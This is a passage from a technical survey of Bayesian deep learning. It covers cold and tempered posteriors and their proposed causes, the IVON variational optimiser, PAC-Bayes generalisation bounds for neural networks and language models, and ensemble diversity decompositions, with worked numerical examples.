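There are two ways to lower the temperature. A cold posterior raises the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T. In the measurement example, T = 0.1 leaves the mean at 0.909 and cuts the variance to 0.0091. A tempered posterior raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T, which at T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every measurement ten times. The mean is then 0.990 and the variance 0.0099. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) explains that the choice matters little with Gaussian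 priors, because a cold posterior is the same as a tempered one with a narrower prior. In the example, that prior has variance 0.1.

Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posterior with Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient descent of Okanohara's model, adding momentum and mini-batches. In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 epochs, collected 27 networks along the way, and averaged their predictions. Accuracy and cross-entropy (the average negative log-likelihood on test data) both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, which amounts to counting every image 10,000 times, the ensemble beat both the T = 1 ensemble and a single network trained with SGD. The best temperatures for a text model classifying IMDB film reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

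They found the same pattern in earlier work. Variational researchers had often multiplied the KL term by a weight below 1, which has the same effect as tempering. The weights ranged from 1/2 down to 0.00001. In one sampling paper, the low temperature came from a programming mistake.

To find the cause, Wenzel and colleagues then tested their sampler on artificial data generated from the prior and the model, for which T = 1 had to be the best temperature on average. T = 1 was best with both their sampler and HMC. But the networks in this test had only ten units per hidden layer, so the result does not prove that the sampler was accurate for ResNet-20. Changing the batch size between 32 and 256 did not remove the effect.

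The prior looked more suspicious. When they drew random ResNet-20 weights from N(0, 1), each network assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. Few people would choose such a prior for image classification. But cooling still helped for every prior variance they tried, and they did not explain why.

### Data augmentation and overstated label noise

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as flipped or cropped ones. They ran HMC without mini-batches on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their CIFAR-10 run took more computation than 60 million epochs of ordinary training and was meant for measurement rather than practical use.

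Without augmentation, the Bayesian ensembles at T = 1 had higher accuracy and likelihood than single networks or deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. On IMDB, T = 1 gave better accuracy and likelihood than any other temperature tested. In a rerun of Wenzel and colleagues' code, the cold posterior effect disappeared when augmentation was switched off.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) explained in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* why augmentation should matter. Suppose each image has K altered versions and every training step uses one at random. In the long run, each version counts as 1/K of an observation. On the enlarged dataset, this gives a tempered posterior at T = K, which is hotter than the Bayesian posterior at T = 1. Training at T = 1/K would make each version count in full, but that is too much if the versions are nearly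 identical, because they then add little information.

The best temperature in the experiments depended on the augmentation, roughly as this account predicts. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, flips, which give two versions of each image, worked best at T = 1, measured by the likelihood of the test labels. Random crops, with about 100 versions, needed temperatures between 0.01 and 0.1, and AugMix, a very varied scheme, needed 0.0001 or less.

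They also argue that the standard likelihood for classifiers overstates label noise even without augmentation. Suppose every combination of class probabilities for an image is equally plausible before we see its label. With 100 classes, the average probability of the labeled class after seeing one label is 2/101, or about 2%. This is far too low for datasets such as CIFAR-100, whose labels are almost always right. Tempering at T = 0.01 amounts to seeing the label 100 times and raises the figure to 101/200, or 50.5%. Real networks do not start from such an even prior over class probabilities, so the calculation suggests the direction of the error but not its size.

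As a test, Kapoor and colleagues replaced tempering with a "noisy Dirichlet" model, which adds the assumption that the network should be confident about some class on every training image. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard model worked best at T = 0.001, while the new model did about equally well at all temperatures, including T = 1. This is good evidence that the standard model was too cautious. However, the new model has its own noise parameter, which they set to one in a million, so the researcher still has to choose how much weight the model gives the labels.

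### Curated labels

Aitchison traces the same excess caution to how people build datasets. Suppose three people label each photograph and the dataset keeps only those they agree on. If a network gives a cat photograph an 80% chance that any one person will label it "cat", the chance that all three choose it is 0.8³, or about 51%. So the correct likelihood for a label that S people agreed on is the ordinary likelihood to the power S. This is tempering with T = 1/S, and it follows from Bayes' rule once we model the labelling. The match is only approximate, because the full calculation also involves the discarded photographs, which researchers usually don't have.

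Aitchison tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. He compared 12,500 images chosen at random with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling reduced the test error by about two-thirds on the high-agreement images and by about 20% on the random ones.

Aitchison also trained on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The cold posterior effect was very large with one label per image and much smaller with all 50. He notes that 50 labels strengthen the likelihood 50-fold, much as cooling does, so we would expect this result under almost any explanation in which one label counts for too little. His explanation gets more specific support from an experiment in which he replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the share grew, cooling helped less and eventually hurt.

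Aitchison expected other causes too, since he found some benefit from cooling on the random galaxies. Later work supports this. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with each of those three factors alone. Seth Nabarro and colleagues built a valid likelihood for augmented images by averaging a network's outputs over the altered versions, and still found the effect. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still poorly describe how the labels arose.

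### Underfitting

All these errors could leave the T = 1 posterior with a poor fit to the training data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* that the cold posterior effect occurs only when there is underfitting, meaning that some other temperature would lower both the training loss and the test loss. Their argument covers tempered posteriors and also appears in a thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024).

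Lowering T always lowers the average training loss of a tempered posterior, for the reason given earlier for Gibbs distributions. The T = 1 posterior therefore underfits in this sense whenever cooling also improves the test loss. The theorem describes the effect more than it explains it, but it does rule out a wrong prior or likelihood that makes the model overfit, because cooling would not help in that case.

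The paper also proves that every tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. On this view, tuning T means choosing among models, and a temperature other than 1 does not break the rules of probability. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected a similar reading for classifiers as incoherent, because the new likelihood sums to 1 only if we add an extra class that never appears in the data. Kapoor and colleagues consider such a class reasonable.

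This makes the role of the temperature T less clear than Bayes' rule suggests. In Gottwald and Braun's terms, a researcher who tunes T on held-out data is using free energy as a trade-off, because the target distribution changes with T.

### Errors in the approximation

Odgers and colleagues found that the mean-field approximation can itself make cooling helpful, even when the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no data augmentation. In the example with 1,024 equal inputs, the mean-field variance for a familiar input is 0.98, while the exact variance is 0.048. Cooling multiplies the mean-field variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged, so T ≈ 0.05 reproduces the exact predictions for such inputs. With two inputs, the right temperature would be about 0.52.

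No single temperature works for all inputs, because the same mean-field approximation understates the uncertainty for unfamiliar ones. On several standard regression datasets, the mean-field predictions of a model with 500 basis functions were compared with its exact predictions, which can be calculated. The best temperature was below 1 for test data that resembled the training data and higher, often above 1, for data that did not.

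This need not conflict with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that cooling made Bayesian networks more robust to corrupted images, because Odgers and colleagues measured how closely the approximation matched the exact posterior, whereas Izmailov and colleagues measured how often predictions from near-exact posteriors were right. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Izmailov and colleagues' HMC ensembles did worse than the other methods, and under heavy corruption they did worse even than a single network. So the true posterior at T = 1 can give poor predictions when the test data differ from the training data.

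The newest comparison also suggests that the approximation matters. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin trained image classifiers on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, combining seven inference methods with four priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷.

The choice of prior made little difference. The cold posterior effect was strong for mean-field methods, which performed worst even at their best temperatures, and weak or absent for methods that train several networks and push their weights apart. Vincent Fortuin, who also worked on this study, had earlier found that heavy-tailed priors reduce the effect, but with slower sampling methods. A crude approximation may hide the influence of the prior. The study had a small tuning budget, fixed the width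 of each prior, and selected settings by accuracy, which could disadvantage methods whose strength is estimating uncertainty.

As of late 2026, the evidence is against a single explanation. Data augmentation, curated labels, poor priors and mean-field approximations can each make T = 1 too cautious. The near-exact experiments suggest that T = 1 works well without most of these errors, but few people have the computing power to run such experiments. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data, and worry about simple priors last. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) proposes tuning T with less computation by maximising a likelihood instead of sampling again at each temperature.

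The temperature may also matter less with more data. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that tempering doesn't affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample. In the measurement example, the predicted variance of a new measurement is 1.091 at T = 1 and 1.009 at T = 0.1. With 10,000 measurements, these fall to 1.0001 and 1.00001. Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so we can't assume they have enough data for the result to apply.

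### Variational training at the scale of modern networks

For years variational training was too slow or too inaccurate for large networks. Yuesong Shen and colleagues changed this in 2024 with IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), an optimiser that trains a mean-field Gaussian with about as much compute as Adam. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) writes the objective that IVON minimises as λ times the average loss plus the KL divergence from the prior, so λ corresponds to 1/T. Setting λ to the number of training examples gives the temperature that Bayes' rule requires.

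*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) lists the steps of IVON. The method draws weights θ from q and computes the mini-batch gradient there, as Bayes by Backprop does. It then multiplies the gradient by (θ − m)/σ², where m and σ² are the mean and variance of q. The average of this product equals the curvature of the loss, which is positive when the gradient tends to be larger for θ above m than below it. A single draw gives a very noisy estimate, so IVON keeps a running average h.

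The mean then moves against the gradient, with a step divided by h + δ, where δ is the weight decay. The new standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}.$$

In the measurement example, the average loss has curvature 1 and the prior corresponds to δ = 0.1. With λ = 10, the formula gives σ² = 1/(10 × 1.1) ≈ 0.091, which is the exact posterior variance. Setting λ to 100 gives 0.0091, the variance of the cold posterior at T = 0.1. Adam also keeps a running average for each weight, but it averages squared gradients instead of curvature and computes gradients at a single point instead of at random draws from q.

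*Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) reproduces Shen and colleagues' results for GPT-2 on web text and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. IVON took almost as long as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, and ended slightly more accurate. Other groups have since used it for different tasks:

- *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) uses it to help a model decide which questions about images to leave unanswered.
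- *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) puts the extra computing cost at about 1% but warns that some settings need careful tuning.
- *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) lowers λ on purpose in reinforcement learning, so that noisier weights produce more varied outputs.
- *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapts IVON to differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example.

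The main benefit users report is better calibration, meaning that the model's confidence more closely matches how often it is right. To get it, they usually have to draw several sets of weights and average the predictions, so answering a question takes several times as much computation as with one network.

The results from smaller tests are worse. In Cheng and colleagues' study, IVON and Bayes by Backprop were the two weakest methods. Cheng and colleagues tuned IVON's learning rate, batch size and temperature but not the starting value of h, which is important for stability according to the audio study, so better tuning might have helped. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two networks on the same one-dimensional data, one with layers of 16 units and one with layers of 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network's predictions were much less certain, as Odgers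 and colleagues' theory of mean-field inference implies.

*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which introduces a rival method, trained a network with 83 weights on 200 examples. IVON diverged for 14 of 20 random seeds, even with the best settings from an extensive search. But on a seed where both methods produced a result, IVON predicted better outside the range of the training data. IVON was designed for large networks, so its instability on a tiny one is weak evidence about how it behaves on GPT-2.

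IVON can minimise a variational free energy for large networks with little extra computation during training. The resulting q may still be far from the posterior, because its family allows no correlations between parameters and only one peak. Odgers and colleagues suggest that this limitation may be why newer methods that drop the independence assumption have done well.

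## PAC-Bayes bounds: the entropy term as a price for overfitting

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") limit the size of this gap for a model drawn at random from a distribution q, and the limit grows with the KL divergence of q from a prior. The q with the best guarantee minimises a free energy, which is the clearest reason to think that entropy protects against overfitting. The bounds are theorems, but for neural networks they are usually far above the real test error, and the tightest ones are tight mostly because of the choice of prior.

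### Why choosing a model causes overfitting

Suppose coin flips decide the labels of ten examples, and 1,000 models guess the labels at random. On average, about one model gets all ten right. If we pick that model, its training error is 0% and its test error is 50%. If we had chosen a model before seeing the labels, its training error would have been an unbiased estimate of its test error.

One remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the number of models we chose from. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of each of M models exceeds its training error on n examples by at most √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). Alquier gives an example with 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The penalty is then 0.062, so with probability at least 95%, a classifier that gets 26% of the training examples wrong has a test error below 32.2%.

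For neural networks, the entropy term is far too large for the bound to be useful. Alquier's other example is a network with about a million weights, each either −1 or +1, trained on 10,000 images. The formula gives 5.9 (he prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic slip). An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out.

PAC-Bayes theory replaces ln M with KL(q‖π). If M networks are equally likely under π, this term is still ln M when q singles out one of them, but it is smaller when q stays spread over many.

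### Proving the bound

Let Φ(θ) be the training error of a configuration θ on n independent examples, and let R(θ) be its test error, the expected error on a new example from the same source. All losses lie between 0 and 1. We fix a prior π and a positive number λ before seeing the data.

We start by moving from the prior to q with the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Setting h = λ(R − Φ) gives, for every q,

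$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[R-\Phi] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\lambda(R-\Phi)}\big].$$

The last term does not contain q. It is large only if the prior gives a lot of weight to models whose training error happens to be misleadingly low, so we need to show that this is rare.

For a fixed model, Φ is the average of n independent losses between 0 and 1. Each loss has variance at most 1/4, so Φ has mean R and variance at most 1/(4n). By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(λ(R − Φ)) over possible datasets is at most exp(λ²/(8n)), the same bound we would get if Φ were Gaussian. Because the prior π does not depend on the dataset, we can average over models and datasets in either order, so the bound also holds for the dataset average of E_π[exp(λ(R − Φ))].

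Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with a probability of at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the expectation under the prior is at most exp(λ²/(8n))/δ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ gives the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[\Phi] + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The bound holds for all q at once because the only random quantity we had to control does not involve q. We can therefore choose q after seeing the data, using any training method. The prior π cannot depend on the same data, because changing the order of averaging would then no longer be valid.

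Suppose 10,000 examples have coin-flip labels from two classes, and every way of labelling them is equally likely under the prior. The models that fit all the labels have a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a q restricted to them has a KL divergence of 10,000 × ln 2 ≈ 6,931. These models memorise the labels, so their training error is 0 but their true test error is 0.5. The KL term raises the bound to 0.59 at the best λ, which correctly reflects the memorisation.

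### The bound in numbers

Suppose q has a training error of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 500 from the prior, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| λ | λ/(8n) | (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.503 | 0.566 |
| 6,340 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.209 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.225 |
| 50,000 | 0.625 | 0.010 | 0.685 |

The best λ makes the two penalties equal. For 10,000 examples, it is √(8n(KL + ln(1/δ))), or about 6,340, and the total penalty is then √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). With n = 100,000 and the same KL divergence, the best λ is about 20,060 and the bound falls to 0.10. Changing the confidence level has a much smaller effect. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the bound for 10,000 examples by only 0.002.

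The proof fixes λ in advance, but the best λ depends on the KL divergence, which we know only after training. The usual solution is to list several values beforehand and split the allowed failure probability δ among them. Allowing every whole number from 1 to 10,000 raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 12.2 and the bound from 0.209 to 0.210.

Other versions have no λ to choose. The best known, by Matthias Seeger and John Langford with an improvement by Maurer, measures the gap between training and test error with a KL divergence between two coin-flip distributions. For the numbers above, it gives 0.15 instead of 0.21. If the training error were 0, it would give 0.05 instead of 0.16, because its penalty then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. This matters for neural networks, which often fit their training data perfectly. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026)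 uses a bound whose λ can be optimised after training without adding a penalty, and shows that this bound has the same value as the Seeger–Langford bound.

### The guarantee as a free energy

Only two terms on the right-hand side depend on q: the training error and KL(q‖π)/λ. Setting T = 1/λ turns their sum into the free energy with a prior, so the q with the best guarantee is the Gibbs distribution. Its guarantee is

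$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[R] \;\le\; -T\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-\Phi/T}\big] + \frac{1}{8nT} + T\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, give an example that can be checked by hand. There are two models, and the prior gives each probability one half. One makes no mistakes on 500 training examples, and the other is wrong on half of them. At T = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the three terms are 0.007, 0.025 and 0.030, so the guarantee is 0.062. The average training error under the prior is 0.25.

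The middle term, 1/(8nT), penalizes low temperatures. The minimum free energy (with a prior) always falls as T falls, so choosing T to minimize it alone would give T = 0. But at T = 0.0001 in this example, the middle term alone is 2.5 and the bound is vacuous. The term accounts for the risk of overfitting, since a low-temperature distribution concentrates on whatever fits this particular dataset.

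F itself, which uses bare entropy instead of a KL term, limits overfitting when the prior is uniform over a finite number M of configurations. In that case KL(q‖π) = ln M − H[q], so the free energy in the bound is F[q] + T ln M, and each unit of entropy that training removes from q adds T to the guaranteed test error. A network with continuous, unbounded weights has no uniform prior that integrates to 1, so F gives no guarantee until someone chooses a prior.

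The bound also explains why wide basins matter, which the earlier comparison of basins by volume did not. Suppose the prior and q are both Gaussian. If q must narrow a weight's standard deviation to a tenth of its prior value, that adds 1.8 to the KL divergence, even if the mean doesn't change. A weight that keeps its prior distribution adds nothing. A KL divergence of 500 allows about 280 weights to be this precise, so a network with a million weights can stay within it only if the loss is flat along nearly all of them.

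The bound is only an upper limit, so the T that minimises it may not give the best predictions. Alquier warns that when the bound is loose, a λ chosen by minimising it will probably work badly in practice. Maurer points out that on easy data, models drawn from the Gibbs distribution can generalise well even when λ exceeds n. Any bound that accounts for this has to depend on the data, and his depends on the shape of the loss landscape.

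### From McAllester to the Bayesian evidence

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first general PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. One common form of McAllester's penalty is √((KL + ln(n/δ) + 2)/(2n − 1)), which again gives 0.21 for the case with 10,000 examples.

Olivier Catoni developed the bound with λ in the early 2000s. His *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification: The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning* (2007) makes the link to physics explicit by describing sets of classifiers with Gibbs distributions and assigning an effective temperature to any q. It also identifies the ideal prior, which is the average of q over all the datasets we might have received. With that prior, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information between the dataset and the drawn model, which measures how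 much the model reveals about its training data. Nobody can compute this prior, because it depends on the unknown source of the data. But it shows that the KL term approximates how much the model depends on the particular dataset it was trained on, which matters because a model that would be the same on any dataset cannot have overfitted.

*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) connects the bound to the Bayesian evidence. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = n, minimising the bound means minimising the variational free energy, whose lowest value is the negative log evidence. High evidence therefore comes with a guarantee about new data, even if the prior was chosen only for convenience.

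This guarantee has two weaknesses. First, the proof above does not cover log-likelihoods, because they are unbounded. Germain and colleagues handle them by limiting how badly a model can do or by making assumptions about how the losses vary, but these assumptions are hard to check on real data. Second, at λ = n, the term λ/(8n) stays at 1/8 however much data we collect. Germain and colleagues note that the bound converges if λ = √n instead, but in our example that gives λ = 100 and a bound of 5.1, so this choice helps only with much more data.

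The evidence and the bound can also rank models differently, because they penalize complexity differently. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the KL divergence enters the log evidence directly but sits under a square root in McAllester's bound. Suppose that, with 10,000 examples, model A has a training loss of 0.10 and a KL divergence of 100, while model B has a training loss of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 500. The negative log evidence per example is 0.11 for A and 0.10 for B, so B has the higher evidence. The bound is 0.17 for A and 0.21 for B, so A has the better guarantee.

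### Measured bounds for neural networks

For years these bounds were vacuous for neural networks of practical size. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on MNIST, using a Gaussian q over the weights. They centred the prior on the random starting weights and used SGD to minimise the bound instead of the training loss. Their bounds on the test error were between 16% and 22%, while the real error was about 3%.

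Another approach uses compression. If a code can describe a network in b bits, we can give that network a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ. A q that puts all its probability on this network then has a KL divergence of b ln 2, which is finite because the code allows only a countable list of networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) produced the first non-vacuous guarantees for networks trained on ImageNet, but describes them as "far from tight". The paper estimates that a sharp bound for a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would require compressing it to about 30 KiB, a tenth of the size the method achieved. We can check this estimate with the formulas above. 30 KiB is 245,760 bits, which gives a KL divergence of about 170,000. With 1.2 million images, the simple bound is 0.37 and the Seeger–Langford bound is 0.33.

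Sanae Lotfi and colleagues improved the compression in 2022. According to a survey in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), they reached a bound of 40.9% on ImageNet. The best guarantees on smaller datasets come from other methods. In 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the real error by training the prior on part of the data.

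Two papers from 2026 give guarantees for the trained network itself, without compressing it or adding noise to its weights. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) trains a second model that is easier to certify, then adds a limit on how often the two models disagree to the second model's guarantee. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a simple nearest-neighbour classifier can read the labels off the network's last hidden layer. Its bound adds up this classifier's error on held-out data, how often the classifier disagrees with the network, and how much the network's predictions change when a fifth of the training data is missing. This bound has no KL term, so it is not a PAC-Bayes bound.

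| Work | Dataset | Measured error | Bound | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | MNIST | about 3% | 16–22% | Random draw from q |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST | about 1% | 11.6% | Compressed network |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | MNIST | 1.0% | 1.6% | Random draw, prior trained on half the data |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 16.7% | Random draw, prior trained on 70% of the data |
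| *Bound to Disagree* | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Trained network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Trained network, no KL term |

For Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the measured error is that of the network at the centre of the prior. On CIFAR-100, Göring and colleagues obtain a bound of 44.6% with a network whose test error is 19.4%. The compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues was 94.6%, barely below the 99% error of random guessing.

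With language models, another difficulty is deciding what to count as an example. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), also by Lotfi's group, treated each document as one example. There are relatively few documents, so the researchers had to compress the models so heavily during training that the models wrote poor text. The group's *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens (words or pieces of words) instead, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Suppose a model of that size compresses to one bit per parameter, for a KL divergence of about 49 billion. The penalty is then about 16% of the largest possible loss with a trillion tokens, but almost five times that loss with a billion documents. Successive tokens are not independent, so the proof needs a version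 of Hoeffding's lemma for sequences.

*Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that improve as models grow. For models trained on 2 billion tokens, the guaranteed loss per token fell from 1.51 to 1.38 as model size rose from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. A loss of 1.38 means the correct token typically gets a probability of 25%. Under a second protocol, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the certified gap fell to 0.26 for the largest model. Bounds based on rounding the weights of ordinary trained models became much worse with size. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the compression approach to models that learn from automatically checked answers, by training only a very small number of added parameters.

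Researchers can also try to measure the free energy in the Gibbs guarantee directly. As λ rises from 0, −log E_π[exp(−λΦ)] grows at a rate equal to the average training error of the Gibbs distribution at that λ. Sampling at a series of temperatures and adding up the training errors therefore gives the free energy. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) does this with noisy gradient descent. In realistic experiments the estimates were coarse and needed calibration. The calibrated bounds were tight, but nobody has proved that they should be, so they are not yet guarantees.

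### Random draws and averaged predictions

The quantity E_q[R] describes someone who draws a new model for every prediction, which few people do. Like F, the bound gives no credit for averaging the members' predictions instead. (For convex losses such as squared error, it does still hold for the averaged prediction.)

A related bound covers a single draw from q and replaces the KL divergence with the log-ratio of q to the prior at the drawn model. Neither bound is finite for an ordinary trained network with continuous weights, because its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite. A finite value requires adding noise to the weights, and the noisy network must still perform well. Göring and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every weight cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on its last hidden layer still reached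 84%. The final linear layer was the fragile part, which may be one reason bounds based on noisy weights are loose.

### How much of the work the prior does

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the training error is distributed under the prior. The network's architecture and the structure of the data affect the guarantee only through that distribution.

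We can therefore calculate how good a prior must be. For a guarantee of 1.5% on 60,000 examples with δ = 0.035, they find that the prior must assign a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to models with a training error below 1%. The simple bound gives the same answer if models with that much prior probability make no training mistakes. Restricting q to them gives a KL divergence of 23.7, and √((23.7 + 3.4)/120,000) is 0.015.

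Even a probability that small is hard to achieve without knowing the labels. A prior might, for example, consist of models that sort handwritten digits perfectly into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and then label the clusters at random. A training error below 1% would require all 20 labels to be right, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A prior that ignores the data will usually give such a low error a much smaller probability.

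Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues get around this by training a network on part of the data, centring the prior on it, and computing the bound on the rest. The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on the examples used to compute it. But the rest of the data could also serve as an ordinary test set for the first network. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated the resulting test-set bound in 14 published cases, and it was tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound in 13. For the MNIST network with a PAC-Bayes bound of 1.55%, the test-set bound was 1.20%. In these experiments the prior is usually so narrow that q can hardly move away from it, so most of the learning happens before the bound is applied.

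Held-out data are still better than PAC-Bayes bounds if the only goal is to estimate how well a network will perform. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) also describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when data are too scarce to set aside, or as a training objective.

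Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that a tight bound with a trained prior "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". This criticism is weaker for compression bounds, whose prior favours short descriptions and can be fixed before anyone sees the data. A non-vacuous compression bound shows that training found a measurably simple network, which would be very unlikely if the labels were random. But it does not explain why gradient descent finds compressible networks on natural data.

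## Why average loss plus entropy does not reward diverse predictions

An ensemble can predict much better than its individual members. The free energy F leaves out this gain because it measures predictions only through the members' individual losses. Its entropy term favours models with different parameters, whether or not their predictions differ. Several researchers have therefore replaced the average member loss with the loss of the averaged prediction. Ensembles trained on these objectives predict better when no single model fits the data, but the resulting q is no longer a belief about which parameters are right.

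### The gain from averaging

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, so the average member loss is 10. The average prediction is 11, so the ensemble loss is 1. The difference of 9 is the variance of the predictions, since each is 3 away from 11 and 3² = 9.

The same relation holds for any set of predictions. Let fᵢ be the predictions, wᵢ their weights (which sum to 1), f̄ the weighted average and y the target. We write fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), square it and average over the models. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel out, which leaves

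$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \sum_i w_i (f_i - y)^2 - \sum_i w_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

Krogh and Vedelsby named the last term the ambiguity of the ensemble in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995). The term does not contain y, so we can measure it on unlabeled inputs. If all the networks are identical, the ambiguity is zero and the ensemble is no better than a single network, however many networks it has.

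More spread does not always help, because it usually makes the members worse. If the models predicted 4 and 18 instead, the spread would rise from 9 to 49, but the average member loss would rise from 10 to 50 and the ensemble loss would still be 1. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, argue against simply maximising diversity for this reason. They trained ensembles of small neural networks on MNIST, giving each network a different random resample of the data. Networks with 20 hidden units disagreed more than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members were individually much better.

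### Log loss and the fair coin

Classifiers usually minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.2 to a fair coin landing heads and another assigns 0.8. Each has an average log loss of −½ log 0.2 − ½ log 0.8 ≈ 0.916. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has a log loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. Averaging therefore reduces the loss by 0.223 per flip, although both models predict poorly.

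Wood and colleagues prove that the decomposition for squared error extends to log loss and several other losses if we combine the predictions in a way that matches the loss. For log loss, we take the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescale the results to sum to 1. The saving is then the average KL divergence of the members from the combined prediction, which does not depend on the outcome. With predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 for heads, the combined prediction is 0.75 and the saving is 0.112 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

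Most practitioners take the ordinary average of the probabilities, which is 0.7 here. The ensemble loss still never exceeds the average member loss, but the gap between them now depends on the outcome. It is 0.043 for heads and 0.294 for tails.

If we only count mistakes, disagreement can even do harm. Suppose three models vote on yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the models disagree just as often, but the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Wood and colleagues prove that no measure of diversity that ignores the right answers can account for the gain from voting, whatever rule combines the votes.

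### The posterior picks one of two bad models

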